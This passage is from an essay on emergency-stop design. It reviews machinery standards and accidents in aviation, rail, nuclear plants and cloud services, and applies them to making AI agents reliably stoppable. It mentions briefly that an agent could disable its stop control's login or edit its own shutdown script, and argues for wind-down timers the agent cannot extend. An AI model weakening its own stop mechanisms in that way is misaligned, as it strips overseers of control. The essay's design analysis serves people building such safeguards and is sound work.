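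ISO's machinery standard treats everything that performs the emergency stop, typically input, processing and output, as emergency stop equipment. A clause quoted by IDEC requires the control parts of this equipment to meet at least safety integrity level 1, or an equivalent grade on another scale. If a designer put a check into the processing stage, the check would become part of the equipment and would have to meet the same minimum. A rule in IEC's 2003 process standard would have excluded a language model. It allowed certain general-purpose logic solvers to be approved for safety integrity level 2 based on their past use only if an assessment showed, among other things, that the system used no artificial intelligence.

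### Restarting is where the gates are

The rules place conditions on restarting a machine after an emergency stop that they don't place on stopping it. The stop latches, so it stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and under ISO's standard no start command can take effect on the stopped operations until then. Resetting the device must not start the machine, only make a start possible, and a person then has to operate the start control separately. IDEC also quotes a requirement that the machine's instructions include inspecting it for the cause of the stop before releasing the button.

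The European Union's regulation sets separate conditions for any start, including a restart. From each control position, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning signal, and people must have time to leave or to prevent the start. Hinged or sliding guards have interlocks that prevent a start until the guard is closed and command a stop whenever it opens, but never block a stop. If a component of the interlocking guard is missing or broken, the machine must not start, or must stop if it is already running.

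When several people work inside a machine, IDEC recommends emergency stop switches that can be padlocked once pressed. Each worker adds a personal padlock and keeps the key. Any one of them can stop the machine, but nobody can reset the switch to restart it until everyone has removed their padlock.

Starting a machine calls for more checks than stopping it because a mistaken start can set a blade moving while someone's hand is next to it. A mistaken stop usually loses some production but leaves the machine in a condition that its designer has made safe. Delay also matters much less before a restart, because a machine at a standstill does almost no harm. Ten minutes of inspection at that point loses ten minutes of output, while the same delay before an emergency stop could lead to a death.

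The regulation allows some exceptions. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation, and the European Commission's guide describes machines with a short work cycle that start when the operator closes the guard, provided the manufacturer has added other protection. A milder kind of stop, the operational stop, leaves the power on so that work can resume quickly. Because a control fault could then set the machine moving, the regulation requires the control system to monitor and maintain the stop. Similarly, a retry timer or a queued message could restart a paused agent.

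### Checks that come before the emergency

Under these rules, designers have to determine whether a stop might do harm before the machine runs. For process plants, IEC listed what the safety specification must contain, including the safe state for each protective function, how quickly the system must reach it, the requirements for manual shutdown, and the procedures for reset and restart. The specification must also identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, such as several units releasing gas to the same flare at once. An engineer can spend several weeks working through such a case with drawings and calculations, which an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do.

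This approach depends on knowing in advance what the machine can be doing when someone stops it. The European Union's regulation is meant to preserve that knowledge for machines that learn or act with some autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An office agent chooses its own steps, so it can reach half-finished states that nobody foresaw. Its designer can't write a shutdown sequence for each one, which is a good argument for some check at the time of the stop. But the designer can reduce the number of bad states, for example by ensuring that each payment either completes or doesn't happen.

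The factory rules can do without an identity check partly because a stranger would first have to get onto the factory floor. Anyone with a stolen login may be able to reach a stop control on a network, so leaving out the check is riskier for an agent than for a press. This is a reason to check who sent the stop command, but not to apply the test that held up the bookkeeper, which concerned the state of the accounts.

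Her firm could have dealt with that problem before the agent's first run by deciding that a stop command lets the payment in progress finish and holds the rest of the batch. Someone could then check the accounts before letting the agent restart.

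## How interlocks and checks have blocked or delayed a needed stop

Machinery rules exclude most conditions that could block or delay a stop. Designers of aircraft, cars, power plants and cloud services have often included such conditions, usually for a good reason. Official investigations and operators' own reports describe what happened when someone needed to stop these systems.

A check may measure the wrong thing and block a safe stop. It may require a confirmation that takes too long in an emergency, or rely on a part that fails along with the rest of the system. A stop command may also depend on code that nobody has used before, and a check that crashes can block every request that reaches it.

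Accident reports, like the incident records that Perez coded, leave out uneventful cases, so they can't show how often such checks do more harm than good.

### A condition that sensors fail to confirm

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind and ran off the end of the runway. A pilot and a passenger died, and 51 other people suffered serious injuries.

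Two of the aircraft's braking systems would be dangerous in the air. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings after landing to reduce lift, and thrust reversers direct engine air forwards. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), software kept both systems locked until sensors detected a landing. The spoilers would rise only if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6,300 kg, or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers required that weight on both legs. The crew could not override these locks, even in an emergency.

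The pilots had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so they came in about 20 knots faster than normal. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right wheels touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and four seconds later the pilots had the reverser levers at full. But the wings were still producing so much lift that the left leg carried too little weight. The sensors didn't register the left wheels until nine seconds after the right ones, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers were fully up two seconds after that, and the reversers took another three to reach full power. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end.

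The sensors may well have been accurate, since the left leg wasn't carrying enough weight. The mistake was to equate weight on both legs with being on the ground. A similar mistake delayed the bookkeeper's message, because her firm's software treated consistent accounts as a safe moment to stop.

The commission attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit when they could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. It also named the locks as a factor. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that braking from the moment the lever moved would have saved about 210 metres, less than the extra 310 metres of runway the commission estimated the aircraft needed to stop. In the five seconds before the locks released, the aircraft covered about 410 metres and slowed by only 10 knots. At the average deceleration it later achieved, it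 would have lost that speed in about 200 metres. By the same calculation, braking from the first touch of the right wheels would have saved about 430 metres, which is enough, although an aircraft resting on one leg could hardly have braked that well.

The commission recommended that Airbus study a way to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency without meeting the software's conditions. An accident two years earlier shows why that is difficult. On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, was climbing away from Bangkok when the reverser on its left engine opened at about 24,700 feet. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee's *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report* (1993), the cockpit recording ended 29 seconds later with sounds that were probably the aircraft breaking up. All 223 people on board died.

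The 767 also had an interlock to keep its reversers shut in flight. The FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, an account by the US aviation regulator, describes two valves that both had to move before a reverser could open. One cut off the hydraulic pressure in flight, and the other held the reverser closed unless the pilots pulled the levers. But the aircraft also had an automatic system that opened the pressure valve to push a slightly displaced reverser back into place, which left only the second valve holding the reverser shut. Investigators never established what moved that second valve. It may have been an electrical fault, as the control wires for both valves ran through the same bundles.

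Engineers had thought that a reverser opening at high speed was fairly harmless. The FAA counts more than 100 earlier in-flight reversals, on several aircraft types, without a report of serious control problems. But the 767's engines sat almost in front of the wings, so the reversed air disrupted the flow over the top of the wing, and Boeing had tested the reversers in flight only at low speed with the engine idling. In August 1991 the FAA ordered airlines to deactivate the reversers on every 767. It allowed them back into use over the following months, but the model that had crashed had to be modified before its reversers could be used again. The FAA later required a third lock.

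Removing the locks from the A320 would have been wrong, because an aircraft spends far more time in the air, where an open reverser can destroy it, than on a wet runway with one landing gear leg unloaded. An emergency override is harder to judge. It might have helped at Warsaw, but it would also have created another way for a reverser to open in flight, through a fault or a pilot's mistake.

A better test of whether the plane was on the ground might have avoided this choice. The nose wheel touched down six seconds before the sensors registered the left leg, so a rule that accepted one main leg plus the nose wheel would have released the locks before the pilots moved the levers. Engineers would have had to ensure that a bounce couldn't satisfy the rule. The A320's designers had already matched the conditions to the danger to some extent. The wheel brakes do nothing in the air, so the only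 condition for using them was that the wheels reach a certain speed.

The same kind of error can block a start. On 20 October 2026 an underground cable fault cut the mains supply to a data centre in Britain that hosts Google's cloud services. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a controller should have started the diesel generators while batteries carried the load for about five minutes. Staff had opened the circuit breaker on a second supply line for repairs, but the controller measured the voltage on the utility's side of that breaker. It therefore detected a healthy supply, although the line wasn't connected to anything in the building.

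The controller didn't start the generators, and it blocked staff from transferring the load remotely. A backup controller ran the same logic, so it made the same error. Staff restored power from a standby line about an hour after the failure. Google kept the check but corrected it, so the controller now uses the position of the breakers as well as the voltage. Twice per shift, the site's staff also practise the updated emergency procedure, which includes manual transfers.

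### A confirmation that takes too long

On 28 August 2009 a Lexus ES 350 went out of control and crashed near San Diego, killing four people. The car had a start/stop button instead of a key. According to *NHTSA wants all keyless ignitions to work the same* (2011), a driver had to hold that button down for up to three seconds to stop the engine.

The hold presumably protected against accidental presses, which could cut the engine in fast traffic. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 94 metres during a three-second hold. A bigger problem is that a driver may not know about the hold. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011), the US road-safety regulator NHTSA found that some buttons needed only a tap, some needed a longer press, and some used different hold times for different functions. A driver who always switches off a parked car with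 a tap has no reason to expect a moving car to need a longer press. In a panic, that driver might press the button repeatedly without holding it long enough to stop the engine.

NHTSA proposed a uniform rule under which the driver would have to hold the button for half a second, whether or not the car was moving, and the engine would have to shut down within one second of the initial push. The agency also considered a separate kill switch in plain view of the driver but did not propose one.

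NHTSA's evidence for the proposal was weak. It relied largely on complaints from car owners, and it acknowledged that these were self-reported and could not show whether the type of ignition had contributed to a crash. It based its argument partly on cost, since most cars would need only a software change and it calculated that preventing one serious injury in three years would justify the rule.

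A car's stop button can also be set to work only when the gear selector is in park, since a car left out of park may roll away after the driver gets out. *Keyless Ignition Comments* (2012), by the firm Safety Research & Strategies, recounts that Chrysler recalled a model in 2008 because drivers could switch off the engine while the car was out of park, take the key fob and leave. Safety Research & Strategies wanted cars to refuse to shut down unless they were in park, but NHTSA proposed a warning sound instead. According to the firm, which rejected the argument, the regulator was concerned that a driver might leave the engine running and risk carbon monoxide poisoning.

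Both approaches carry risk, but a warning has a clear advantage when the car is moving, because the engine stops and the driver can deal with the gear selector afterwards.

Removing the hold entirely would probably have been a mistake, because an accidental touch could then have switched off the engine at speed. The half-second hold keeps most of the protection against accidental touches and removes most of the delay. Making the action the same in a parked car and a moving one may matter even more, because drivers then practice the emergency stop every time they park.

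### A part that fails along with the rest

At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the power that held up the reactor's control rods ran through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opened, the rods would drop and shut the reactor down. On 25 February 1983, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent its shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. NRC, the US nuclear regulator, put the delay at about 30 seconds in a bulletin, while the plant's owner gave it as 25 seconds in NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

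The manual command worked because it also reached the breakers by a second route. According to the NRC bulletin, the automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, which opens the breaker when its own supply voltage is cut. The manual switch also energised the shunt trip coil. The undervoltage attachment was meant to be fail-safe, since a loss of power would trigger it, but that didn't help when the mechanism stuck. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

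Either breaker should have worked if the other failed, but both depended on the same kind of attachment, with the same maintenance problem, so worn attachments could disable both. On two earlier occasions, one breaker at the site had failed to open automatically because of this maintenance problem.

The same double failure had happened three days before. On 22 February an operator shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds after the automatic signal, which hid the failure of both breakers. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, the investigation focused on the reasons for the manual shutdown and did not discover that the breakers had failed. The plant's staff then restarted the reactor with an automatic shutdown that didn't work.

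The remedy at Salem was to give the automatic stop signal another way to reach the breakers. There was no check to remove, because nobody had to satisfy a condition before stopping the reactor. The NRC required plants of this type to connect the signal to the shunt trip coil as well, and to test the different trip devices independently while the plant was running. Separate tests matter because pressing the manual switch would open a breaker even if its undervoltage attachment had stuck, so that test alone would not reveal the fault. The NRC also required operators to have a programme for analysing each unplanned shutdown before restarting.

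Both trip devices still acted on the same breakers, so a breaker that jammed internally would have stopped both from working. NRC staff proposed a further rule to make the shutdown equipment more diverse. An AI agent would have an equivalent weakness if two stop buttons both sent their commands through one server.

A login check can also depend on the system that is failing. Cloudflare runs a network that relays traffic between websites and their visitors, and on 18 November 2025 much of it failed for more than two hours. Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from automated programs, also failed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the login page for customers' own settings used Turnstile. Customers who weren't already logged in and had no access token for the programming interface therefore couldn't make urgent changes.

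Security systems also kept some Cloudflare staff from the tools they needed to fix this outage and another in December, and some internal systems were unavailable. Cloudflare did not publish how many minutes this added to the outages.

Cloudflare was right to keep its access controls, because without the login anyone could have changed how customers' websites worked. It set out instead to remove the circular dependencies or provide a quick way around them. It is also revising its "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra privileges in an emergency, and holding more frequent drills. A firm that runs agents could likewise make sure that the login for its stop control doesn't depend on an account or service that the agent can disable.

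### A stop that nobody has tried

Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 began with a command to turn off an internal testing tool. Engineers were increasing the amount of each web request that the company's firewall could inspect, to protect customers against a newly disclosed vulnerability, and the tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a firewall rule that misbehaves.

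Cloudflare had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule of the type "execute", which triggers another group of rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The killswitch correctly skipped the rule, but later code tried to read the results that the rule would normally have produced and raised an error because they didn't exist. The fault had been in the code for many years.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached Cloudflare's entire network within about a minute. Websites that carried about 28% of the network's web traffic began returning errors. Automated alerts prompted the company to declare an incident at 08:50, but engineers didn't reverse the change until 09:11. Service returned a minute later, after an outage of about 25 minutes.

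In this case the stop command took effect at once, and stopping caused the harm. Cloudflare releases new software to employees first and then to growing shares of customers, with automatic checks at each step. The killswitch command bypassed that process because the company sent configuration changes everywhere at once. A gradual rollout would very probably have exposed the error while it affected few customers, and the delay would have done almost no harm because nobody urgently needed the testing tool to stop. This is good evidence against exempting every stop command from every check.

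But the killswitch also exists to stop rules that are doing damage. A gradual rollout would leave such a rule running on most of the network while engineers checked the first few servers. Cloudflare has decided to introduce controlled rollouts for any configuration change because it considers near-instant changes useful in many cases but rarely necessary. That policy could delay a needed stop unless the break-glass procedures include a fast route for the killswitch. Using the slow route for planned shutdowns and the fast one for emergencies would suit both uses better.

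Testing in advance would reduce the need to choose. Engineers could have tried the killswitch on each type of rule in a test environment, where an error would have done no harm. The killswitch had worked before, but only on other types of rule, so its earlier successes were weak evidence that it would work on this one.

Killswitches can still be useful despite these problems. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on the reliability-engineering blog Surfing Complexity, says, "I am a huge fan of killswitches as a reliability feature". It argues that the more ways operators have to alter a running system, the better they can deal with unexpected behaviour.

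### A check that breaks

Service Control, a component of Google's cloud services, checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. On 12 June 2025 it crashed worldwide and requests began to fail. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Two weeks earlier, Google had added code for extra quota checks. It had introduced the code region by region, but the new part never ran during the rollout because only a particular kind of policy change would trigger it. On 12 June, a change of that kind, with some fields left blank by mistake, spread to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

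The code had an off switch, which the engineers called a red button. Staff identified the cause within 10 minutes, but the button wasn't ready to roll out until about 25 minutes after the incident began, and the rollout finished at about 40 minutes. In one large American region, the restarting programs then overloaded the database they relied on, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first incident report.

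Most of the blocked requests were ordinary, but a gate that fails this way blocks every kind of request, so a customer who tried to shut down a runaway program through the same interface would presumably have received the same error. The program might well have kept running, since the crash affected the requests and not necessarily the machines.

Google couldn't sensibly remove Service Control, because it also keeps out people who have no right to use an account. Its remedy, as reproduced by Ventrata, was to separate the component's functions and make them fail open, so that requests still go through when a check breaks. Failing open is a modest risk for a quota check, where some customers may exceed their limits for an hour, but it would be reckless for a check on who may withdraw money.

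A check on stop commands is closer to the quota check in this respect. A broken payment check should block an agent's payments until someone repairs it, but a broken stop-command check should usually let the commands through. An unneeded stop normally does less harm than an agent that nobody can stop. An attacker could exploit this rule by crashing the check and then stopping the agent, so it suits systems that can halt safely, but not thrust reversers on an aircraft in flight.

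## When an abrupt stop is itself dangerous

The best argument for checking a stop command is that the person giving it has usually noticed one danger, while the running system may be controlling others, such as heat in a reactor or a loaded train on a slope. An abrupt stop would release them. Whether a stop does harm therefore depends on the state of the system, which is what an admissibility check tests, and the software may have better information about that state than anyone in the room.

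The machinery rules don't settle this argument, because they exclude many of the systems it applies to. The European Union's regulation excludes aircraft, trains, ships and most road vehicles. It also excludes machinery in nuclear installations if complying with the regulation could undermine nuclear safety. The factory rules therefore can't simply be applied to these systems. But the exclusions don't prove that an emergency stop button would be dangerous there, since most of these systems have their own safety laws.

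### Designs that halt and designs that carry on

In a fail-safe shutdown valve at a chemical plant, a spring typically pushes the valve shut while power or compressed air holds it open. Pressing stop cuts that supply, and so does a broken wire. Perez notes that this arrangement is the dominant practice in the process industry, although the standard doesn't require it. Its great advantage is that most faults in the stop path cause an unneeded stop rather than block a needed one.

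Stopping whenever power or signal is lost only works if the system can quickly reach a safe state. If an airliner's fuel valves closed whenever they lost power, an electrical fault could shut down healthy engines in flight. A fail-operational design therefore uses backup components to keep running after a fault, for example three flight computers with two-out-of-three voting. But a lost signal then can't count as a stop command, so a broken wire in the stop line may go unnoticed until someone needs to stop the system.

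Some ways of stopping are gentler than cutting the power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for an AI agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Kill the agent program and revoke its passwords immediately |
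| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then power goes off | Finish or reverse the step in progress, then kill the program |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and power stays on | Pause, with memory and passwords intact |

A category 0 stop isn't always the quickest. A heavy grinding wheel that loses power may coast for a minute, while a motor that still has power can brake it in seconds. The emergency-stop standard accepts categories 0 and 1 but not category 2, in which a fault could restart the machine, as it could after an operational stop.

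### Stopping in order

Some chemical reactors rely on a pump to carry away the heat of the reaction. If an operator cut all power, the pump would stop, but the material inside would keep reacting and heating up. It is safer to cut off the feed first and keep the cooling running until the reaction has died down. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown, and lists a runaway reaction, excess pressure and a toxic release among the possible results of getting it wrong.

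Under American law, a court order that halts a workplace because of imminent danger must let the necessary people stay to shut down "in a safe and orderly manner". The rules on operating procedures call for an emergency shutdown that is both safe and timely. Neither provision justifies keeping a dangerous plant running. Engineers set the order of steps beforehand, and operators or automatic controls follow it during the shutdown.

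The controls that run the sequence then need protection too. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down when the controllers detected a fault and went to their safe state. An agent with permission to edit its own shutdown script could do the same damage without malice, such as while tidying up old files.

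A train that halts between signals may be hit from behind by the next one. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which Perez consulted, required the rear guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. The guard took these precautions after the train had stopped, so the driver could brake without anyone first having to show that the line behind was clear.

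Regulators have staged stops in a similar way for whole fleets. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. According to Perez, the order took effect immediately but allowed aircraft already in the air to continue to their next planned landing. Aircraft in flight could not safely stop at once, so the order treated them differently from aircraft on the ground.

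### Where a train comes to rest

London Underground built a similar distinction into the passenger alarm. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how the alarm works on Central Line trains. If any part of the train is at a platform, pulling the handle applies the emergency brake. Between stations, the train continues to the next station while the driver hears an alarm and can talk to the passengers. The system works this way because staff can best deal with an emergency in a station. In a deep tunnel, passengers would have a live rail beside them and no platform to step onto.

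This is a check on a stop command, and it depends on the state of the system. The delay is brief, since the next station is usually a couple of minutes away. The check limits only the passengers' handle, so the driver can still brake.

On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train as it left Holland Park station. A passenger pulled an alarm handle when the train had moved about five metres. The alarm worked, and the trouble began after the brakes came on with part of the first carriage in the tunnel and the rest of the train at the platform.

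Those five metres changed the rules on opening the doors. If the train had been fully in the platform, the driver would have had to open the doors before investigating. Because it was partly in the tunnel, he had to investigate first, decide whether to open them, and then follow a procedure for the doors beyond the platform. He asked the passengers what was wrong and heard "fight" when they were shouting "fire". Passengers set off seven alarms in all, but he thought one alarm was repeating. He then walked back into the train without his radio. The controllers could see on camera that people were climbing out, but they couldn't reach him.

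The first passenger climbed out between two carriages about 100 seconds after the train stopped, and about a dozen others followed, including children. A manager opened one set of doors after roughly three minutes, and the driver opened the rest of the doors at the platform just under a minute later. Nobody reported an injury. RAIB concluded that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire. The smoke seems to have stopped when the train did, because the motor was no longer working. Climbing out was more dangerous, since anyone who slipped could have fallen onto the track.

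The check on the doors had a good reason, but the driver could have isolated the one set of doors in the tunnel and opened the others from the start, as eventually happened. A control that did this in one step would have kept people out of the tunnel without making them wait for an investigation. An announcement to the whole train might have helped as much, because passengers in most carriages had no sign that anyone had noticed the alarm. People who tell an agent to stop and see no response may also improvise, by pulling cables or revoking passwords at random.

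Almost the same thing happened ten years later. On 5 May 2023 a train stopped with two of its six carriages in the tunnel at Clapham Common, and its doors stayed closed. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024) estimates that 100 of the train's 500 passengers got out by themselves. Railway Gazette quotes the investigators' finding that staff training used Holland Park as an example for years, until someone removed it from the syllabus. London Underground had also reviewed the design of the alarm system after the first incident and, according to *Recommendation(s) Status*, proposed no further action. If a stop procedure relies on people remembering what to do next, they need to practise it regularly.

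### What holds the system still afterwards

In the worst of these accidents, shutting down a locomotive allowed a parked train to roll away. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* describes the accident. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, with about 7.7 million litres of crude oil aboard. He set the hand brakes on seven vehicles, shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running.

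Hand brakes work without power, and railway rules required them to hold the train by themselves. But the engineer tested them while the locomotives' air brakes were also on. According to JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2014), this made the hand brakes seem stronger than they were. The train was relying partly on the air brakes, which would hold only as long as a locomotive kept supplying air pressure.

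At 23:40 a caller reported a fire on the train. Firefighters put it out by shutting down the lead locomotive with its emergency fuel cut-off, and they also switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. Both actions followed railway instructions. With no locomotive running, air slowly leaked from the train's brake system. At about one in the morning the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, where the fires and explosions killed 47 people.

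If an interlock had prevented the shutdown of the last running locomotive while the train depended on its air, the train would have stayed where it was, but with a burning locomotive at the head of 72 tank cars of oil. The firefighters needed to stop the engine and to know that it was supplying air to the brakes. More than an hour passed between the call and the train's first movement, which was probably enough time to start another locomotive or set more hand brakes.

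A human approval step might not have helped either. The firefighters and a track foreman discussed the train's condition with the railway's traffic controller, who was a qualified engineer and had parked trains at Nantes, but nobody restored the air supply. If someone had asked the controller to approve the shutdown, he would very likely have agreed. A note in the cab saying that the air brakes were helping to hold the train could have been more useful than his approval, but the engineer believed the hand brakes were enough.

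Canada's transport ministry responded with rules about the state in which crews leave a train. Perez reports that it banned leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track while coupled to tank cars loaded with dangerous goods.

Moving after a stop can also be dangerous. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told the federal safety regulator that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to get out of traffic. Perez notes that California suspended the company's driverless permits.

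Pulling over is normally a sensible way to finish a stop, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is also a new movement, and here the software started it after misjudging what had just happened. The steps of a carefully prepared shutdown sequence can therefore do harm too, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace checks on stopping with such a sequence. The car didn't need to check for people near its wheels before it halted, but it should then have stayed where it was unless a check showed that nobody was there.

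### When there is no safe state nearby

An airliner that loses all thrust just after takeoff will be on the ground within a minute or so. Yet pilots need a quick way to cut the fuel to an engine that catches fire or fails. On many Boeing aircraft, each engine has a fuel switch with a mechanical lock, so a pilot must lift the switch before moving it from "run" to "cutoff". Like the collar around an emergency button, the lock prevents only accidental movements.

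On 12 June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, crashed moments after take-off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to Aviation News Online's *Engine fuel switches cut off before Air India crash, preliminary report finds*, both fuel switches had moved to cutoff, one second apart. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other says he did not. Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025) reports that India's investigators drew no conclusions and assigned no blame at that stage.

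The cause of the crash was still undetermined in late 2026. In 2018 the US regulator had issued a bulletin warning that the locks on such switches could disengage. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* notes that Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, which were optional. After the crash the airline checked the locks on all its 787s and 737s and found no problems, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Air India says no issues found*. Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026) reports that the Indian government told parliament in July 2026 that investigators had so far found no defect in the crashed aircraft's locking mechanism. They were still examining the thrust control module, which contains the switches, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

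On 18 November 2026 the government told India's Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly complete, according to Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026). The government asked for another two to three weeks, according to Mehta in *Air India AI 171 Crash*.

Until investigators establish why the fuel was cut off, nobody can say whether a stronger check would have saved the aircraft. A software rule against cutting off fuel near the ground might not protect against a fault further along the wiring, and it could keep a burning engine running. A narrower rule, against shutting down both engines within a few seconds of each other, would still let pilots easily stop a single burning engine. But pilots who have lost thrust in both engines may have to restart them by moving both switches to cutoff and back to run. The rule would have to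 recognise that situation correctly, and a test of this kind went wrong at Warsaw.

Even so, the case for some gate is much stronger here than on a press or a conveyor. A wrongful stop can kill everyone on board, the few people with access to the switch are highly trained, and a lock that takes a fraction of a second to lift barely delays them.

### Half-finished work

An abrupt stop can cause harm even when no machinery is involved, for example when an agent is partway through paying an invoice. The agent might record that it is about to pay, send an instruction to the bank, wait for confirmation and then mark the invoice as paid. If it is stopped between the instruction and the confirmation, the firm doesn't know whether the money has gone. The firm then risks paying twice if it tries again, or leaving the supplier unpaid if it doesn't.

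The standard remedy is for the program to give each payment a unique reference and record it before contacting the bank. After a sudden stop, a clerk then only has to look up the reference to see whether the payment went through. If the bank's system supports it, the program can also resend the instruction with the same reference, and the bank will ignore any duplicate.

Changing a database is often slow, and stopping halfway can leave the data inconsistent. Suppose an agent converts a million prices from pounds to pence by overwriting them one at a time, and a stop arrives after 400,000. The column now contains both units, so an entry of 1,250 could mean £1,250 or £12.50. The agent could have run the conversion as a single transaction, which the database either completes or undoes entirely. But a transaction that large can lock other users out of the table, and undoing it may take as long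 as running it did.

A better plan is to leave the old prices alone and fill a new column in batches of a thousand rows. Each batch is a small transaction that also records the last row converted as a checkpoint, a saved position from which work can resume. A stop at any moment loses at most one batch, and the firm's other software keeps using the old column until the new one is complete.

Neither method can take back something that an outsider has already received. A designer therefore prepares compensating actions, such as refunding a payment or cancelling a booking, to offset completed steps. If the agent has completed steps $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_j$ when the stop arrives, the program runs their compensations in reverse order, $C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$. The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. A firm that has ordered goods and then booked a van to collect them should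 cancel the van first, or the driver may arrive when there are no goods to collect.

Compensation has limits. A supplier may refuse to return money, and a correction sent after a mistaken email doesn't make anyone forget the email. The larger worry, as in San Francisco, is that the system keeps acting on a wrong belief after the stop. An agent that has misjudged which invoices were duplicates might reverse the valid payments. It would be safer for an ordinary program to follow a written list of compensations, with a person approving any that involve money. That approval can take all morning without much harm because the agent is already off.

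Some of an agent's work continues after the agent is stopped. Perez points out that a halted system leaves behind tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them. If the bookkeeper stops her agent at five in the afternoon, the customer reminders it scheduled for two the next morning will still go out. One solution is to make every scheduled job expire unless a running agent renews it.

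Cancelling all of an agent's scheduled jobs can cause harm. An agent might switch off nightly backups while changing a database and schedule a job to switch them back on. If a stop cancels that job too, the backups stay off, and the firm may not find out until it needs one. The designer therefore has to mark which jobs a stop should cancel and which it should let run.

An agent is hardest to stop safely when people rely on it continuously, because its task never finishes. For example, if an agent answers a clinic's telephone at night and passes urgent calls to a nurse, stopping it at 3 a.m. could leave a patient's call unanswered. The clinic would do better to have the telephone system forward every call to the nurse whenever the agent is off than to forbid stopping the agent at night. The nurse would have to take non-urgent calls too, but the agent could be halted at any moment because the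 telephone line would be fail-operational and keep working without it.

### A time limit on winding down

Finishing a payment or a batch takes time, and a malfunctioning agent may never finish. A controlled stop therefore needs a deadline, after which a hard stop applies even if the work is unfinished. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of machines, already works this way. It sends a program a shutdown signal and by default kills it 30 seconds later if it is still running.

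For an agent, the stop command would immediately block all new work and allow only the current step to finish or be undone. Without that restriction, a runaway deletion would continue while the agent shut down.

How long should the deadline be? Let $g$ be the harm done by each second of winding down, $A$ the damage from a hard stop in the middle of a step, and $r$ the chance that the step finishes in the next second, given that it hasn't finished yet. Waiting another second is worthwhile as long as

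$$r\,A \;>\; g.$$

Suppose a half-made payment costs 50 units to sort out, each second of delay costs 1 unit, and the payment has a 20% chance of finishing in the next second. Waiting that second saves 10 units on average, so it is worth the delay. But a payment that normally takes five seconds and is still going after thirty is probably stuck. If its chance of finishing has fallen to 1% a second, waiting another second saves only half a unit on average, and the program should cut it off. A designer can estimate this chance, $r$, from records of ordinary payments, which are far more plentiful than records of emergencies.

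The timer that limits the wind-down has to run outside the agent program, or the fault that caused the emergency could freeze the timer too. The agent shouldn't be able to extend it. A second press of the stop button could skip the wind-down altogether, since the person at the keyboard may know that the damage is worse than the designer assumed.

### Whether to stop, or only how

A wind-down delays a stop command but can't block it, and the deadline caps the delay. An advocate of checking stop commands could still object that this is a gate, because the designer has looked at the state of the system and held back the stop, much as the bookkeeper's software did. But her software could hold the command indefinitely. In the earlier comparison, the share of needed stops that a wind-down blocks on purpose is zero.

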